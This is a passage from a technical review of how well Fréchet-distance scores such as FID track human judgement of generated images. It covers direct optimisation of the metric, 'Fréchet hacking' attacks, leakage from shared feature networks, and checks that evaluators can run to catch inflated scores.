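The high agreement on PartiPrompts is partly circular. The benchmark has no real photographs, so Koo and colleagues used people's favourite image for each prompt as the reference. SDXL won about 70% of its comparisons and so supplied many of the reference images, which helps it get a low distance. The same may be true of HPD v2, because its real photographs had an FID of 13.11, which would have been 0 if they had been the reference set. The human ranking on HPD v2 is also surprising, since GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, came out slightly ahead of real photographs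 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 came ninth of ten.

COCO is the most informative of the three tests, but it has problems too. The arena's voters did not judge the pictures that the researchers scored. A set of 1,000 images is also too small for 1,536 DINOv2 features. The CMMD values reached 66, above the limit of 40 for rescaled CLIP vectors, so the program probably skipped the rescaling.

The choice of networks may also have favoured cFreD. The researchers tested all 1,849 combinations of 43 image networks and 43 text networks against the PartiPrompts votes. With only four models to rank, some combinations would do well by luck.

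Koo and colleagues also tested the common practice of reporting FID alongside a CLIP score. The weighted sum of the two that best matched human judgement on COCO ordered 60% of the pairs correctly. The same weights ordered only 30% correctly on HPD v2, worse than FID alone. A fixed formula for combining the two scores is therefore risky, and it is better to report them separately.

### Grids against real photographs

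In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested ImageNet generators with better FID scores than real photographs. Voters saw two grids of nine pictures from the same class, without knowing their source, and chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes, and the researchers split ties equally between the two sides.

Some comparisons paired a generator with a version that the researchers had trained further to lower its Fréchet distance on three feature networks. Both versions generated images from the same random noise. Voters preferred the further-trained version in all three generator families. The training improved both FID and FDr⁶. For the largest pMF model, for example, FID fell from 2.29 to 0.77 and FDr⁶ from 6.87 to 1.89. The votes therefore support the training method, but they do not show which score better matches human judgement.

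Other comparisons matched a generator with real validation photographs. People chose the photographs more often, even against the best generator, the further-trained version of the largest pMF model. FID wrongly ranks this generator ahead, with a score of 0.77 against 1.68 for the photographs (lower is better). FDr⁶ ranks them correctly, with 1.89 for the generator and 1.00 for the photographs.

Only 17 people voted, casting an average of 172 votes each, so one person's taste can noticeably affect the result. The researchers do not say who the voters were or how they recruited them. The generators may also have received fewer votes because they were run with the settings that gave the best FID.

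For the best current generators, asking people to choose between grids of images may be more useful than asking them whether images are real or fake. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites several recent studies of AI-generated media in which people did only slightly better than guessing. If error rates are close to 50% for every generator, they can't be used to rank the generators. People can still consistently prefer one generator's grids in side-by-side comparisons, because they only have to decide which grid is better.

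### Should a set-level score predict realism?

A defender of FID can argue that it was never meant to predict realism. FID compares sets of images, so it reflects both quality and variety, while a person looking at single images judges only quality. FID and human ratings should therefore disagree whenever a generator gives up quality for variety, or variety for quality.

In some cases, a distance can reasonably disagree with human ratings of realism because it also reflects variety. Strong guidance made DiT-XL-2's images look more realistic to people but much less varied, and its FD-DINOv2 got worse. Here the distance is the better guide for a user who needs variety.

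Greater variety does not explain GigaGAN's low FID on ImageNet. Stein and colleagues measured variety within each class using Vendi scores, and GigaGAN's variety was much further from that of real photographs than most diffusion models' was, even though GigaGAN had a better FID.

The researchers also checked whether people mistake unusual pictures for fakes, which would put varied generators at a disadvantage. About 13 people had judged each of the 2,000 real images per dataset, so they could compare how often people called an image fake with how rare it was in feature space. They found no correlation on ImageNet or faces, and a small one on bedrooms and CIFAR-10, which they attribute to flawed "real" images, such as computer-rendered bedrooms. Removing the 6% of images that people most often called fake made the correlation on bedrooms statistically insignificant. On CIFAR-10, a correlation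 of 0.22 remained with Inception features but almost none with DINOv2.

Comparing FID with FD-DINOv2 gives stronger evidence against the defence that a score measuring variety will unavoidably disagree with people. Both use the same formula, and Stein and colleagues computed them on the same images, so the variety of the images was the same too. If the defence were right, changing the network should not have removed so much of the disagreement.

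But a distance could also agree with people because it gives variety too little weight. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 emphasises quality more than variety. The strongly guided DiT-XL-2 had the second-best FD-DINOv2 of the 11 ImageNet generators, despite its loss of variety. A score that ignored variety might match the human error rate even better, so correlation with that rate is not enough reason to choose a feature network.

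When a score and people disagree, it helps to measure variety separately. The distance may be right if the generator people prefer is much less varied, but the features are probably at fault if it is at least as varied. Jayasumana and colleagues did not measure variety in the Muse test, but the two versions used the same seeds and produced much the same content, so variety probably doesn't explain why one version lost on 92.5% of prompts. Variety cannot explain the result with real photographs either, since held-out photographs from the same source have the right variety and quality.

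The disagreement on COCO probably has a different cause. Arena voters choose the picture they like, while the distance measures resemblance to casual photographs of everyday scenes, so a polished picture can win the vote and still be far from COCO. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* found that the effect of the reference set persists with other feature networks, so a developer who wants to please arena voters needs a different reference set or a preference model.

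A small human study is often affordable. Stein and colleagues paid participants about £1.90 each for a median of 15 minutes, so 25 people cost less than £50 per generator, before the recruitment platform's fees. The standard error of an ImageNet generator's error rate was about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between two generators must be about 4 points to be statistically significant. The gap between DiT-XL-2 (28.6%) and the latent diffusion model LDM (30.9%) was too small. With 100 people per generator, the cost would rise to about £190 and the necessary gap would fall to about 2 points.

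## Recognising a score that has been optimised directly

A Fréchet distance is weaker evidence of a generator's quality if the generator was trained to lower it. For years such training was impractical, because a usable estimate takes tens of thousands of images and one training step handles about a thousand. In April 2026 Yang and colleagues published FD-loss, a method that gets around this limit. Their generators reached record FIDs on ImageNet, but the same experiments show that FID can fall far without a matching improvement in the images.

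### How to train on a Fréchet distance

Training a network means computing a number called the loss, working out how each weight affects it (the gradient), and adjusting the weights to lower it. The Fréchet distance can serve as the loss because every term in its formula has a gradient. *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020) tried this on several GANs. Adding FID to the loss of SNGAN, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, lowered its FID from 21.81 to 11.48. This raised the question of whether the images had improved too.

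FID is hard to optimise directly because it needs many images. A batch of 1,024 gives a very poor estimate of the covariance matrix for 2,048 features, and backpropagating through 50,000 images at every step would take far too much computation. When Yang and colleagues trained the one-step generator pMF-B on the distance computed from each batch alone, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

FD-loss estimates the distance from a large pool of images but computes gradients only through the current batch:

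1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real images' features once. Generate 50,000 images with the starting model, an already trained generator, to get initial values of μ, the mean of the generated features, and M, the average of each feature vector multiplied by its own transpose.
2. At each step, generate 1,024 images and compute their features.
3. Update the running values: μ = 0.999 μ_old + 0.001 μ_batch, and M = 0.999 M_old + 0.001 M_batch. The covariance is M − μμᵀ.
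4. Compute the Fréchet distance between the running values and the real ones.
5. Adjust the generator to lower this distance, treating μ_old and M_old as constants.

With Inception features, this took pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 0.81. Storing the features of the 50,000 most recent images in a queue also worked, giving an FID of 0.89. A queue of 500,000 was too long because it contained features from outdated versions of the generator. FID still improved from 3.31 to 1.22, but FDr⁶, which averages the distance relative to real validation images over six feature networks, worsened from 13.70 to 17.67.

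This kind of training is spreading. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) applies it to the decoder, the part of a generator that turns compressed codes into pixels, and cites similar work on generators that build images from discrete codes.

### Training on one network and scoring with another

Yang and colleagues trained copies of pMF-B on the distances from different feature networks, then scored every copy with all six. Each row of the table is a training choice. The columns after FID give FDr for each network, where real validation images would score 1.

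| Trained on | FID | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.31 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
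| MAE | 6.42 | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception cut FID by about three quarters, but the ratio fell by only 16% with SigLIP2 and 10% with CLIP. The images moved closer to real photographs on all six networks, so some of the gain is real, but FID greatly overstates it.

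Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled FID, to 7.71, yet it gave the best FDr⁶ of any single network. Part of that gain was to be expected, because SigLIP2's own ratio was the largest of the six to begin with. Its fall from 31.03 to 3.61 accounts for 58% of the drop in FDr⁶. A fairer comparison leaves out the network used for training and averages the other five. That average fell by 43% after training on MAE, 38% on SigLIP2, 37% on ConvNeXt, 32% on DINOv2 and 20% on Inception. By this measure, training on MAE probably improved the images in general the most, and training on Inception the least.

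Yang and colleagues found that the copy with the lowest FID did not make the best pictures. Copies trained on newer networks had higher FIDs but produced objects with better structure. The evidence for this is example images, because voters in the study saw only images from generators trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE combined.

Scores based on the newer networks can also miss defects. Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to turn JiT generators, which normally take 50 steps, into one-step generators. Compared with the original 50-step model, JiT-L trained on SigLIP2 alone improved its SigLIP2 ratio from 19.37 to 2.20, but its MAE ratio worsened from 8.07 to 27.68. A score based only on SigLIP2 features would have missed this damage.

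Training JiT-B on Inception features gave a one-step generator with an FID of 0.76, against 3.71 for the original. But its FDr⁶, a broader score, was worse, at 22.48 against 15.65. The trained generator's precision and recall were 0.76 and 0.67, almost the same as for real photographs (0.75 and 0.66), so they did not reveal the problem either.

### Good scores for broken images

To see how far Inception-based scores can be pushed, Yang and colleagues deliberately overtrained pMF-B on them with 100 times their usual learning rate. The resulting model had an Inception Score of 660, nearly three times that of real validation images (232). Its FID was 2.09, better than the original pMF-B's 3.31 and close to SiT-XL's 2.12. But its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr⁶ rose to 50.66. Other early runs reached FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1 with similarly poor images.

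Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this Fréchet hacking and show that it doesn't require changing the generator. They froze pMF-B and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the pattern left visible fine-grained artefacts across the images. FID probably fell because the pattern moves the features of all the images in roughly the same direction, which can close part of the gap between the average features of generated and real images.

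Ordinary training can drift the same way. When Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B on Inception features, the Inception distance improved by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the CLIP distance worsened by 8.5%. A developer who watched only FID would have seen progress and continued training.

### A feature network that keeps learning

A frozen feature network has fixed blind spots, and a generator can keep exploiting them for as long as training lasts. The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, AdvFD, adds a feature network that changes during training. It starts as a copy of Inception, and training alternates between two moves:

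1. Adjust the generator to lower the Fréchet distance on the frozen networks (SigLIP2, MAE and Inception) plus 0.1 times the distance on the learning network.
2. Freeze the generator and adjust the learning network to increase the distance between real and generated images.

The learning network resembles the opponent in a GAN, except that it produces features instead of a verdict on each picture. Without a safeguard it could cheat by simply enlarging its features, which raises the Fréchet distance without revealing any new flaw. AdvFD therefore rescales the features f at each step to

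(f − μ_r)(Σ_r + εI)^−½,

where μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of the real images' features, I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.001. This gives the real features a mean of 0 and a covariance close to the identity, whatever their original scale. When Gao and colleagues left out the rescaling, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its images fell apart.

The fairest measure of the method is the average FDr on ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which the frozen part of the training did not use. AdvFD lowered this average from 5.46 to 3.20 for JiT-L, but only from 2.72 to 2.57 for pMF-L, so the benefit depends heavily on the generator. In a control experiment on JiT-B, adding the extra Inception network but keeping it frozen worsened the average slightly, from 8.45 to 8.71, while letting it learn lowered the average to 6.03. This suggests that the gain comes from letting the extra network learn.

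These three networks were not entirely independent of the training, though. ConvNeXt was trained on ImageNet's labels, as Inception was. Gao and colleagues also tried four weights for the learning network's distance and chose 0.1, which gave the best average across the three networks. A network's score is no longer a clean test once it has been used to choose settings, even if the network never supplied a gradient.

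### Matching the moments on purpose

FID depends only on the first two moments of a distribution, its mean and covariance. Chen exploited this to build an artificial batch with an FID of 0.003 from features that did not come from pictures, and Berthet and colleagues exploited it using pictures.

They begin by constructing a set of points with any desired mean μ and covariance Σ. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of Σ, uᵢ the corresponding unit eigenvectors, and α = √Tr(Σ). For each eigenvector, they place one point at μ + αuᵢ and another at μ − αuᵢ, each with probability λᵢ / (2 Tr(Σ)). For example, if two uncorrelated features have mean 0 and variances 3 and 1, then α is 2. The points are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each with probability 3/8, and (0, 2) and (0, −2), each with probability 1/8. The variance of the first feature is 2 × 3/8 × 4 = 3, and that of the second is 2 × 1/8 × 4 = 1, as required.

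For Inception's 2,048 features, the recipe gives 4,096 points. Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of a single picture and adjusted the pixels of each copy until its features came close to one of the points. The changes were too small to see, so the researchers magnified them 100 times for display. They then measured how much of each score remained.

| Score on Inception features | Share of the original value left |
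|---|---|
| Squared distance between the means only | 2.6% |
| Sliced FID | 4.2% |
| FID | 11.2% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 12.2% |
| MIND | 31.1% |

The set still looked like one picture repeated 4,096 times, which is complete mode collapse, yet its FID had fallen by almost 90%. MIND fell least, but still by more than two thirds. The attack did not target MIND, whose sorted projections also have gradients, so a direct attack could probably push it lower. Replacing the distance while keeping the same feature network therefore offers only partial protection.

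This attack requires access to the individual images and an intent to deceive, so it is unlikely to explain a good published score. Selecting generated images to match the real images' mix of ImageNet labels takes less effort and can also lower FID without visibly improving the images. An unintended overlap between training and evaluation is a more likely explanation than either.

### When training and evaluation share a feature network

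Many developers use pretrained features simply because they make training faster or better. If the score uses the same or closely related features, the generator may get a better result for reasons that have little to do with how its images look.

*Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021) describes an early example. Its discriminator, the network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, works on the features of a pretrained network instead of on pixels. The developers compared several such networks by FID, which ranged from 1.65 to 12.38. A search like this can favour networks that resemble Inception. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used one of these GANs when they found the mismatch, described earlier, between FID and visible quality on faces. StyleGAN2, the better generator, had a CLIP distance about 40% lower than the projected GAN's, whereas matching the labels had lowered CLIP distance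 by less than 1%.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) lists GANs with an ImageNet-pretrained discriminator under a separate heading, "With ImageNet feature leakage", so readers can compare its own GAN, which uses no ImageNet pretraining, with similar models.

Diffusion models are increasingly trained using DINOv2 features. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that REPA trains a diffusion model so that its internal features at an early layer match DINOv2's features of the clean image, patch by patch. REPA-E also tunes the autoencoder, which compresses images into codes and back. With representation autoencoders, the diffusion model generates a pretrained network's features, and a decoder turns them into pixels. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features alongside FID, on the grounds that it agrees better with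 human judgement. That is a fair reason in general, but a weaker one when the generator was trained to match or generate DINOv2 features.

### Real improvement or built-in advantage?

If a gain comes only from shared features, it should be large on the shared network and small on unrelated ones. Yang and colleagues published ratios for each network, which allow a rough test. The next table shows how much lower these ratios are for three generators that use pretrained features than for SiT-XL, which doesn't.

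| Feature network | SiT-XL with REPA | REPA-E | RAE-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 33% | 44% | 45% |
| ConvNeXt | 40% | 37% | 11% |
| DINOv2 | 46% | 69% | 73% |
| MAE | 31% | 55% | 41% |
| SigLIP2 | 39% | 69% | 77% |
| CLIP | 28% | 64% | 56% |

With REPA, the DINOv2 ratio fell the most, as we would expect from a built-in advantage. But the other ratios also fell by 28% to 40%, so most of the improvement appears to be real. RAE-XL's ratio fell more with SigLIP2 than with DINOv2, and by more than half with CLIP, so its good DINOv2 score can't be only an artefact of shared features. Its small gain on ConvNeXt is harder to explain. The generators also differ in their guidance, and RAE-XL is larger than SiT-XL, so pretrained features may not account for the whole gain.

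A cleaner test keeps the generator fixed and changes only the features used in training. Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues did this for one-step ImageNet generators in *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026). They trained each generator from scratch to minimise a transport distance, related to the Wasserstein distance, between the features of its images and those of real images. The feature networks had learned either to imitate Inception or DINOv3 or to fill in hidden parts of images, as MAE does. The researchers used CLIP only for scoring.

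| Features used in training | FID | FD-DINOv3 | FD-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134.56 | 90.45 | 195.85 |
| Inception | 4.88 | 68.84 | 78.19 |
| DINOv3 | 3.60 | 43.87 | 17.07 |
| MAE, 75% hidden | 6.66 | 40.87 | 25.87 |
| MAE, 50% hidden | 3.46 | 57.48 | 31.02 |

The Inception-trained generator had a better FID than the one trained on MAE features with 75% hidden, but its images were substantially worse. Its FD-CLIP, computed with a held-out network, was three times as high, which is consistent with the worse images. When the researchers scored the Inception-trained generator with the same network used to train it, the distance was just 0.17.

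However, generators trained on a metric's features did not always score best on that metric. The generator trained on DINOv3 features came second on FD-DINOv3, behind an MAE-trained one, and the Inception-trained generator was not the best on FID. Van Assel and colleagues attribute this to small training batches, which match images more reliably with some features than with others. A score that uses the same network as training is therefore worth checking, but the overlap alone is not a reason to dismiss it.

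### Warning signs and checks

The most useful check is to score the generator with a feature network that played no part in its training or tuning. Confirming this takes some investigation, because pretrained networks can enter through the loss, the discriminator or the autoencoder. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that an ImageNet classifier can also distort FID when developers use it to filter the training images or to steer sampling. KID, precision and recall often rely on ImageNet classifiers too, so their agreement with FID adds little evidence.

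The held-out network should also be a different type of network from the ones used in training. Van Assel and colleagues left FD-DINOv2 out of their main table because DINOv2 belongs to the same family as DINOv3. By the same reasoning, CLIP is not a fully independent test of a generator trained on SigLIP2, since both networks learned from captions.

Excluding the networks used in training from the score can change a ranking. After Yang and colleagues trained JiT-H on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE, its FDr⁶ was 2.65, better than REPA-E's 3.04. But those three networks are among the six that FDr⁶ averages. On the other three, JiT-H averages 4.44 and REPA-E 3.33. This reversal comes entirely from CLIP, where JiT-H's ratio is 10.37 and REPA-E's is 6.28. It is a reason to doubt JiT-H's lead, but it doesn't firmly show that REPA-E is better.

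An FDr below 1 is another warning sign, since the generated images score better than new real photographs. It is weak evidence with Inception features, because BAR-L has a ratio of 0.61 although it was not trained on the distance in that comparison. It is much stronger evidence with MAE features, where the lowest ratio among the existing generators was 2.52, whereas pMF-H reached 0.35 after training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE. The CLIP ratio of pMF-H was still 5.77. Very low ratios on one or two networks and much higher ratios on the others suggest that the generator was trained on the networks with the low ratios. Copied training images can also push a ratio below 1, so it is worth checking for them before attributing the result to the loss.

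Looking at the images takes little effort and catches the worst cases. The evaluator should fix the random seeds in advance, so that nobody can pick the best pictures, and view the images at full size, because shrinking can hide fine patterns. Averaging several thousand generated images is another simple test for a repeated noise pattern, because the content of the pictures blurs together while a pattern added to all of them remains.

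If the scores still disagree, a small human vote can show whether a lower distance means better pictures. Yang and colleagues ran one partly because they worried that FDr⁶ might be just "a broader but still hackable automatic metric". Their vote is a good example because it used the same starting noise for both versions of a generator and included real photographs.
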